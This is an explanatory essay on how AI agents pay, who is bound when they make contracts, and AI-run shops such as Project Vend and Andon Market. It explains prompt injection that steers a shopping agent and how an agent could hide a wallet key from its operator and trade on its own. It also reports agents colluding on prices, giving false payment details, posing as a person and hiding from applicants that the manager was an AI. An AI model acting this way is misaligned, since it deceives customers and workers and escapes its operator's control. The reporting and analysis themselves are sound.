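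An agent holds this account in roughly the way an employee holds a company card. The business is the customer, and the agent can pay the wholesaler only with the business's permission. If the business withdraws that permission, the agent keeps none of the money.

Ant also covers 100% of losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. Citi and Wells Fargo leave both risks with the customer. Ant has an advantage because it designed the account and can see what the business allowed, while Citi sees only a login. Even so, the guarantee is evidence that a payments company can take on these losses as a commercial product. It will be more informative once Ant has paid claims for a year or two.

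American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood's agentic accounts have their own balance, hard spending limits and a one-tap button to shut the agent off, while the user assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders. If the shop's operator puts 500 dollars in such an account, a confused agent can lose all of it but can't reach the operator's other 9,500.

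### Paying with a card token

A card number is dangerous to share because anyone who copies it can use it at almost any shop. Card networks had already reduced this risk for phone payments by letting banks replace the number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, such as on one particular phone. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced versions for AI agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay.

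To let the agent buy kettles this way, the operator first registers a card and proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint. The card network issues a token tied to that card and that agent, and the operator limits how much the agent may spend and where. The agent gives the token to the wholesaler at checkout. The network matches the token to the real card, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.

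A thief who copied the token could do little with it elsewhere, and the operator can cancel the token without replacing the card. If the kettles never arrive, the operator can dispute the payment, and the issuing bank may then take the money back from the wholesaler's bank, a process called a chargeback.

Chargebacks fit an agent's mistakes less well. They are usually granted because someone used the card without permission or the seller failed to deliver what it promised. Neither ground applies if the agent orders 20 kettles with the wrong plugs, because it had permission to use the card and the wholesaler sent what it ordered. American Express has tried to fill this gap. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, it verifies that an agent's payment reflects what the user intended and extends its purchase protection to payments by agents.

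An attacker may also cause the mistake through prompt injection, which means hiding text in a web page or message that the AI model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A wholesaler's page might contain invisible instructions to choose the most expensive kettle. The token's limits cap the loss but don't prevent it, because the agent is still spending at an approved seller within an approved amount.

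### Signing what the agent may buy

The bank in this example can see a 500-dollar payment to a wholesaler, but it cannot know that the operator asked for ten kettles at no more than 20 dollars each. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this as a general problem for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

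Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with the support of more than 60 companies, to supply the missing record. The protocol centers on the payment mandate, a signed digital record of what an agent may buy, for whom and up to what amount. The mandate is signed with a key on the user's device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the mandate makes the signature invalid.

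The original design has two main ways of buying. In one, used when the operator is present, the agent fills a basket and the wholesaler commits to the price. The operator then signs a mandate for that exact basket, so neither the agent nor the wholesaler can change the order afterwards without detection.

If the operator will be away, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as up to 20 electric kettles for no more than $500 by Friday. The agent may complete any purchase that meets those conditions. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the human was present, which helps the bank judge the risk.

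A payment made under AP2 still goes through a card, a bank transfer or a stablecoin, so the operator's chance of getting the money back depends on which one the agent used. The mandate adds evidence. If the agent bought 30 kettles on a mandate for 20, the operator can use the mandate to prove that the order went beyond the instructions, and the wholesaler should have refused it.

A mandate gives the operator less protection when the agent makes a bad purchase that the mandate allows. Suppose a manipulated agent pays 25 dollars each for 20 kettles worth 15 dollars each. The operator loses 200 dollars on an order that meets every condition, and the wholesaler can use the signed record as evidence that the purchase was authorized. A narrower mandate would reduce this risk, but writing one for every purchase takes up the time that the operator hoped to save. Grossman and Hart described the same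 problem with contracts, where specifying every term in advance can be impractical.

Someone also has to track spending against the limit. If two wholesalers each receive a valid mandate for 500 dollars, and the payment provider doesn't record the first purchase before approving the second, the agent can spend 1,000 dollars. A thief who obtained the signing key could write their own mandates, so the key belongs in a phone's secure chip rather than in the agent's files.

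### Checkout inside a chatbot

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month as AP2. Its first version had a narrower purpose, to let someone buy from a shop without leaving ChatGPT. The buyer confirms every order in that version, so the shop's operator would choose the kettles with the agent's help.

ChatGPT sends the order to the wholesaler's computer system, which returns the total with tax and delivery. The operator checks the total and confirms. ChatGPT then sends the wholesaler a payment token that only this wholesaler can use, up to the agreed amount and for a short time. The wholesaler charges the token through its payment provider. The wholesaler remains the legal seller, can refuse the order, and handles returns and refunds as it would for any other customer.

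A thief gains almost nothing from a stolen token of this kind, and the agent cannot overspend unless the operator approves the higher price. The weak point is the operator's attention. A manipulated agent can recommend a poor kettle, and an operator who has already approved many sensible orders may approve this one without reading it. Even so, the October PYMNTS article reports survey findings that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

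### Paying a web server directly

Cards are poorly suited to very small payments because the seller often pays a fixed fee of around 30 cents on each one. An agent comparing kettle prices might want to buy a thousand pieces of data at one cent each. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced the x402 payment protocol for such purchases in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but websites hardly used.

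An x402 payment has four steps:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a price list.
2. The server sends back code 402 with the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server, or a service it uses, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, and the server sends the price list.

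The exchange can take a few seconds, and neither side needs an account with the other. The signed authorisation names the payer, the recipient and the exact amount. It also has an expiry time and a single-use number, so a dishonest server can't charge again with an old signature.

The kettle wholesaler could take its 500 dollars the same way, but the operator should be cautious about agreeing, because no bank can reverse the payment once it is on the blockchain. If the kettles never arrive, the operator has to either persuade the wholesaler to return the money or go to court. This hardly matters for a one-cent price list, since a buyer who receives nothing can stop using the server.

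x402 itself does not require a spending limit. The wallet's balance caps what the agent can spend, and the operator or wallet provider can program other limits. Without those, an agent stuck in a loop that makes 100 one-cent requests per second would spend a dollar a second and empty a 500-dollar wallet in just over eight minutes. A thief with the private key could empty it in a single transfer.

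AP2 can use x402 to move the money. The AP2 mandate records what the operator allowed, but the payment is made with a key, so an agent that has the key can pay any seller that doesn't ask to see a mandate.

### How much agents actually spend

The number of payments is a poor measure of how much agents buy. Ant's protocol lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001, and a million payments of that size total one dollar. Public blockchains make payments easy to count but don't identify the parties, so a developer's test looks like a purchase. So does a transfer between two wallets owned by the same person, who may be trying to make a new token look popular.

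Measuring agents' real purchases would require adding up the dollars paid to independent sellers, excluding tests and payments between wallets with the same owner. The available surveys measure other things. The October PYMNTS article reports that 37% of AI "power users", the heaviest users, treat AI as their main tool for managing finances and banking. That 37% could include people who ask a chatbot for budgeting advice but never let it pay for anything.

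Darwinium, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 500 leaders in fraud, risk and security, and 55% said they had already seen legitimate agent activity connected with actions on customer accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). This suggests agents access accounts fairly often, but the figure includes balance checks as well as transfers, and Darwinium benefits if banks worry about agents.

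The number of sellers that accept stablecoins is a better indication of how useful a wallet is to an agent than the number of payments. Tearsheet reports that 1 of 148 firms in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland used stablecoins. If that is typical, an agent whose only money is in a stablecoin wallet can buy data and computing from technology companies but would struggle to find a kettle wholesaler that accepts its money. This could change quickly if payment companies convert stablecoins to dollars for sellers, who would then not need to hold stablecoins.

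### Spending power and possession

Nearly all of these designs give an agent spending power but not possession. The agent can start a payment, but somebody else can refuse it or switch it off. To have possession, the agent must also be able to keep everyone else from the money.

| Way of paying | Who authorises | What limits the agent | Who can reverse or refund | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
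| Operator's bank login | Operator, by sharing it; the bank may block it | Balance and bank limits | Bank, if the law requires it or it agrees | Spending power |
| Ant's Account for Agent | Business | Permissions and monitoring | Ant covers losses from tricked or mistaken agents | Spending power |
| Card token | Operator sets it up; card issuer approves each payment | Amount and type of seller | Seller or card issuer | Spending power |
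| AP2 mandate | Operator, by signature | Terms of the mandate | Depends on the payment method | Spending power, unless the agent has the only wallet key |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Operator, order by order | One seller, one amount, short expiry | Seller or card issuer | Spending power |
| x402, operator controls the wallet | Operator, through wallet settings | Balance and programmed limits | Seller only | Spending power |
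| x402, only the agent has the key | Agent | Balance | Seller only | Possession |

Whether an agent possesses money depends on who can use the wallet's key, not on the protocol, since the last two rows both use x402. Many wallet providers keep the key on their own systems, and the agent sends them requests, which they can refuse. In another arrangement, the wallet is a small program on the blockchain. The operator has a master key, and the agent has a limited key that lets it spend up to, say, 50 dollars a day until the operator cancels it.

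An agent that creates its own key may not be the only one with access to it. The agent is software, and whoever controls the computer it runs on can usually read its files and memory. To keep the key from the operator, the agent would need to store it on a machine that the operator can't inspect. It could rent one with its own money, or use a processor with a sealed area that hides data even from the machine's owner. So the shop agent could have a secret wallet, but it would need to hide the key from its operator as well as create the wallet.

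Possession is weaker still if the agent's 500 dollars are in a stablecoin, because the operator may not need the key to recover them. A court can order the issuer to freeze the tokens at the agent's address, and some issuers can also cancel them and issue replacements to their rightful owner. The operator would have to find the address and get the order before the agent moved the money. If the agent had already exchanged the stablecoin for bitcoin, the operator would again have to find the key, because bitcoin has no issuer that a court could order to freeze it.

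## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract

Suppose the shop's operator allows the AI agent to order up to 100 kettles, but it orders 1,000 at 25 dollars each. The wholesaler's software accepts the order within a second, before any human on either side has seen it. The bill of 25,000 dollars is due in 30 days and is two and a half times what the operator put into the business. A bank's terms can settle whether the bank or its customer bears the loss from a bad payment, but contract law determines whether the operator owes the wholesaler for the 1,000 kettles.

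### Contracts that no human reads

Courts dealt with machine-made contracts long before AI. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting money in, even though nobody on the owner's side knows the customer is there. The Singapore Court of Appeal cited this reasoning in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades between computers.

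When both sides use machines, no human intends anything at the moment of agreement. Most US states deal with this by statute. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model text for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 has three rules:

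- Two "electronic agents" can form a contract for their users, even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms they reached.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, for example when someone clicks a button knowing that the click will complete an order.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic agent is a program or other automated tool that starts actions or responds to messages without a human reviewing each one. According to the official comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. A shop operator who sets an agent to work buying stock therefore has the necessary intention, even if the operator never thought about a particular order.

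Section 9 attributes an electronic message, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments include the acts of the person's electronic agent. One example is a computer that sends out purchase orders when stock reaches a set level, which is much like the shop agent's job. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. But they foresaw in 1999 that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

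UETA gives people a right to undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's agent, but gives operators no such right when their own agents err. For example, a customer who wants one kettle but types 11 can undo the order if the shop's agent gave no chance to correct it. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the kettles and not have benefited from them.

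The comments also discuss a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose computer changes the number to 1,000. If the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only the seller skipped a check that would have caught this one, the buyer can get out of the order. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. The shop agent's order may not count as such a change, because the operator never sent an order for 100. The agent wrote the order for 1,000 itself, which looks more like a bad decision than a garbled message.

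### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide to each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as AI models often do.

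On formation, it resembles UETA. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's action, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide's suggested factors for identifying this person are who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. In the kettle example, these factors point to the operator, even though the operator rents the model from a developer. The operator may have a separate claim against the developer, which the model law leaves to other rules.

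Attribution settles only whose order it was, and other law decides what follows from that. Countries can also adopt an optional article 8 on unexpected output. Under it, the wholesaler could not rely on the order if two conditions held:

- The operator could not reasonably have expected the order.
- The wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it.

The first condition may be hard for operators of AI agents to meet. The better known it is that agents sometimes order the wrong quantity, the harder it is to argue that a wrong quantity could not reasonably have been expected. An operator whose agent had over-ordered twice before would probably fail to meet the condition. A court could soften it by asking whether the operator could have expected this particular order rather than an error of some kind. The guide's reference to the circumstances of "the particular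 action" supports that reading.

Businesses can avoid some of the uncertainty by agreeing in advance who bears the risk of unexpected orders. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for automated contracts between businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

### Why the law treats the agent as a tool

Both UETA and the model law treat software as something a person uses. Agency law reaches the same result because only a person can be a legal agent, and that status depends little on intelligence. DeMott points out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a child can act as an agent and bind an adult to a contract that the child could not make alone.

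DeMott compares an electronic agent to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the agent malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user like the user of any other faulty equipment.

An operator can therefore be worse off with software than with a human buyer. A human who ordered 1,000 kettles against instructions would have lacked actual authority, so the operator would usually owe the wholesaler only if the buyer had appeared to have authority. The operator could also sue the buyer for breaching an agent's duties, listed by the American Law Institute, to stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions. Software owes its operator no legal duties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists, like lawyers, have worked hard on making agents do what their principals want, but have thought too little about loyalty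 and about third parties such as the wholesaler.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to an Air Canada webpage that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

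Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

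The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly gives false information and another person loses money by relying on it. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada had been careless, whereas the wholesaler suing for the price of 1,000 kettles would have to show only that there was a contract and that the order was the operator's.

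### Whose knowledge counts when computers trade

*Quoine* is a harder case because the software on both sides did what its programmers told it to do. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The number of orders on the exchange fell over the following days.

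If software run by B2C2, a trading firm, found too few orders to calculate a price, it would work from a preset price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's system calculated from the shortage of orders that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

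Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it or, in some cases, if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, knew. They considered his knowledge from the programming until the trades, so a firm that later learns of a mistake and leaves its software running to exploit it cannot rely on its earlier ignorance. They asked whether Boonen knew or ought to have known, when he set the fallback price, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

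He had not. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority added that the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any human trader who saw the prices would have recognised a fundamental mistake, as B2C2 did the next morning when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because this was easy and would not harm third parties. The majority gave more weight to certainty. They reasoned that the traders had chosen to let their software commit them without a final check, so the court should not add one afterwards.

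Mance's approach would be easier to apply to AI agents. The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so their programmers' intentions are a good guide to what they will do. A developer trained the shop agent's model and the operator wrote its instructions, but neither chose the number 1,000. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the law of mistake for such systems.

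Suppose the wholesaler also uses an AI agent to sell, and that agent logs "this quantity is probably an error" but accepts the order anyway. If a human sales clerk had written that, agency law would normally treat the wholesaler as knowing it too. But the law does not clearly recognize a tool's knowledge, and the programmer knew nothing about the order. The wholesaler could profit from an error that its own system had detected, unless a court extended the rule for human clerks to software.

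### A thousand kettles under three rules

Under strict attribution alone, the operator has bought 1,000 kettles. If the operator accepts 100, and the wholesaler resells the other 900 for 20 dollars each, the operator owes the wholesaler the shortfall of 4,500 dollars. This rule gives operators a good reason to set hard limits on their agents, which they can usually do more cheaply than a wholesaler can investigate every order. Its weakness is that the operator would owe the money even if the wholesaler had known the order was wrong.

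Apparent authority would protect the operator in that case. This doctrine binds the operator if the wholesaler reasonably believed the agent had authority and if that belief came from something the operator said or did. Courts could apply it to software only by analogy, since the shop agent is not a legal agent.

DeMott describes two cases that suggest when an AI agent's contract might bind its operator. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company's agent was allowed to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's income. He hired them on the industry's usual unconditional terms, and the company was bound because the singers did not know about the limit. Likewise, an operator that privately instructed its agent to buy at most 100 kettles would still be bound by an order for 1,000 if similar shops often ordered that many.

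In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an email address at Recovery Express bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for about 116,000 dollars bounced. The court held that a company email address alone did not make it reasonable for the seller to believe he had authority to act for the company. An order from the shop's email address would not by itself prove authority to spend 25,000 dollars either.

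Under a rule of mistake, the order stands unless the wholesaler knew, or in some legal systems should have known, that it was an error. A tenfold quantity at a normal price is a much weaker sign of a mistake than a price 250 times the market rate. A wholesaler that receives orders for 1,000 kettles every week would have no reason to suspect this one.

| Rule | Nothing about the order looks unusual | The agent has never ordered more than 50 | The wholesaler has seen the limit of 100 |
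|---|---|---|---|
| Strict attribution alone | Operator bound to 1,000 | Operator bound to 1,000 | Operator bound to 1,000 |
| Apparent authority | Operator bound, if the operator's own conduct suggested authority | Uncertain; wholesaler must show its belief was reasonable | Operator not bound to 1,000 |
| Mistake | Operator bound to 1,000 | Uncertain; operator must show the wholesaler had reason to know | Operator can probably escape |

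UETA and the model law both attribute an agent's actions to its operator by default, but allow exceptions for mistakes. An operator is therefore likely to pay for an agent's bad order unless the seller had some warning. A limit in the agent's private instructions doesn't warn the seller, but a payment mandate does if the seller must check it before accepting an order. If the parties agreed to this check, it might also count as a procedure for catching errors under UETA.

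### An agent with no operator

All these rules assume that a person is behind the agent. Suppose the shop agent takes the 500 dollars in its secret wallet, moves to a rented server and orders 20 kettles for a business of its own. UETA defines a transaction as something between two or more persons, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities. If the wholesaler is the only person involved, there is no transaction and section 14 does not apply.

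The model law has the same gap. Article 7 attributes the order to whoever uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL regards the system as a tool without a will or legal personality, and rules out attributing the order to it.

A court would probably look first at the former operator, who deployed the agent but no longer controls it or benefits from what it buys. If the operator knows that the agent still orders in the shop's name and does nothing, the wholesaler has a reasonable claim. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a person can be liable for carelessly letting others believe that a deal is on that person's account. That argument fails if the agent trades under a new name and the operator doesn't know it is still running. *Machines Without Principals* considers this possibility using the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which becomes an "agent"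 of no one at some point before it turns murderous.

The agent could still buy kettles by paying in advance, because an exchange that both sides complete rarely needs a court. But the wholesaler may have nobody to sue if it delivers on credit and the agent doesn't pay, and the agent cannot sue if the wholesaler keeps the money and sends nothing. Such an agent would struggle to borrow, sign a lease or enforce a guarantee. A company such as the proposed AIC could be the missing party to the contract, but only if someone had set one up and the agent traded in its name.

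## AI agents that run businesses and hire people

A company paid the bills for each of the best-documented businesses run by an AI agent. It was usually Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests whether AI systems can acquire resources by themselves. Andon Labs built a simulated vending business, then helped an agent run a small shop in the offices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Since April 2026, an agent called Luna has managed a shop with human staff for Andon Labs.

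### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs began work on Vending-Bench in late 2024. In this simulation, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The first models struggled to carry out several actions in a row, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company. After concluding that someone had hacked its bank account, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI. Andon Labs counts Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as the first model to beat the human baseline.

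Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder second version, in which an agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with 500 simulated dollars, and each model's score is its average over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make 206 dollars a day for most of the year, or roughly 63,000 in all. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even the best models fell far short of that estimate.

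In August 2026, Andon Labs reported a test in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure isn't comparable to scores from solo runs, because rivals take customers and push prices down.

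The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If real competitors in the United States agreed on a minimum price, it would be a crime even if they didn't keep to it. The score counts only money, so a model that profits from such a deal looks more competent than one that refuses to join.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a tiny but real shop with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop in the first phase, which lasted a month, according to Futurism reporter Al-Sibai. The software developer Willison reproduces Claudius's instructions in *Project Vend*. They called it the owner of a vending machine and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

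Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. It could also email wholesalers, but the emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. People from Andon Labs also restocked the fridge.

The shop lost money. Claudius passed up a customer's offer of 100 dollars for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost 15 dollars online, and said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic also reports that Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

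For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. The business grew to three cities and now rarely had a week with a loss. Claudius still could not access a payment interface, so a human had to be involved in every purchase.

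Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In Fama and Jensen's terms, this separated the party that proposes decisions from the party that approves them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the arrangement worked badly overall. Cash approved eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently and tripled refunds. It also made a $64 error when subtracting sales of $2,649.20 from a revenue target of $15,000. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash's approval added little protection.

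Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters run a machine, and the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

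Agents' financial results are nonetheless improving. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. technews reports that by the end of that year, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit.

### The shop on Union Street

Andon Market is a much bigger test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of opening a shop there and running it at a profit. Luna had a budget of 100,000 dollars, a company card and access to the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6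 and works through email, a phone line and security cameras.

SFist (2026) reported that nobody was there to serve customers on opening day because Luna had failed to schedule any staff. Thirteen days in, the agent wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had started a book club. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, found that by September the 100,000 dollars had shrunk to 60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

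The real loss is probably more than 40,000 dollars. Rent is 7,500 dollars a month, or 37,500 for five months. Andon Market's website listed 56 opening hours a week, and staffing them with one clerk at 20 dollars an hour would cost about 24,000 more. Rent and one clerk come to over 60,000 dollars before Luna buys any stock. Sales can't have covered the difference between that and 40,000 if they didn't pay for the model. Unless the landlord gave the shop some months free, Andon Labs must be paying part of the costs from other funds.

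An ordinary owner might have closed the shop by now. Andon Labs' founders said from the start that they didn't expect it to make much money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. That is harsh, since the company also publishes its agents' failures, but publicity may well be worth more to Andon Labs than the shop's candle sales. If so, the shop's survival isn't evidence that it is a good business.

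A sister test in Stockholm, a café run by an agent called Mona, is also losing money. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

### Competence with someone else's money

| Test | Money | Period | Result | Human help |
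|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 500 simulated dollars | One simulated year | Best models well below a good strategy in late 2025 | None during a run |
| Project Vend, first phase | Shop's own balance | One month | Loss | Restocking; Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Shop's own balance | Several months of 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Purchases, deliveries and rescues from bad deals |
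| Andon Market | 100,000 dollars | Since April 2026 | 60,000 dollars left in September | Sales staff; Andon Labs reviews major decisions |

The agents are good at individual tasks in running a shop, such as finding suppliers, answering emails and placing orders. They are worse at remembering what they decided last month and at noticing what any person in the room would see. For example, Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. Errors like these may disappear with better models. Luna's model is several releases old, and Andon Labs reports that both the shop and the café improve whenever it installs a newer one.

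Human help makes it harder to judge how competent Luna, the store's AI agent, is. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an article Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. If the clerk catches Luna's mistakes before they cost the store money, the store's accounts make Luna look more competent than it is.

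Other features of the test make Luna look worse. An SFGate reporter who wanted a soda had to order it from Luna by telephone because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, and Luna misheard "Olipop" as "lollipop". No shopkeeper trying to make money would choose that arrangement. No one gave a human manager the same lease and 100,000 dollars, so there is nothing to compare the loss with. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first half-year.

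We can learn even less about independence from the tests. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, supplied the money and can switch Luna off. Luna nevertheless told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, and Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its owner. By the four tests for an economic principal, Luna is in the same position as the shop agent that spends its operator's money. Luna makes most of the daily decisions, but Andon Labs keeps the profits and owes the debts.

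A claim to own the shop is also weak evidence about what Luna wants, because a model whose prompt calls it an owner will naturally repeat that. Anthropic, for example, opened its instructions to Claudius by calling it the owner of a vending machine.

To test the agent's independence, someone would have to remove the company's money and its power to stop the agent, which no responsible company would do in a shop full of customers. Luna also hasn't made any profits, so the results don't show whether it would hand them over or try to keep them.

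### From the job advert to the dismissal

Of an agent's powers, hiring affects other people most directly, and an agent can now do most of it on its own. When the Stockholm café needed a barista, its lead agent posted job listings, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

Luna's job advert in San Francisco didn't mention that the manager was an AI, and according to RetailWire, Luna told applicants only if they asked. Luna reasoned that the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". A human recruiter might leave out an unattractive fact for the same reason, but few facts about a job matter more than who the manager is.

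Luna interviewed applicants by video call for 5 to 15 minutes and offered jobs to about half of them. It did most of the talking and so learned little about them, which suggests that it probably chose mainly on the basis of CVs. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, although the shop was in California. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that he was one of three.

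Luna gives the staff instructions, and they decide how seriously to take them. One clerk sometimes ignores a request to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

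Luna monitored its workers poorly. It wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. In August, Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance from the company. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

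Luna only proposed the firing, which is the first of Fama and Jensen's four steps, and Andon Labs prompted it to do so. News reports that called this the first time an AI had fired a person therefore overstated Luna's part. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. That may be true, but one case can't show whether AI managers are gentler than human ones, especially when the company guided the agent towards dismissal.

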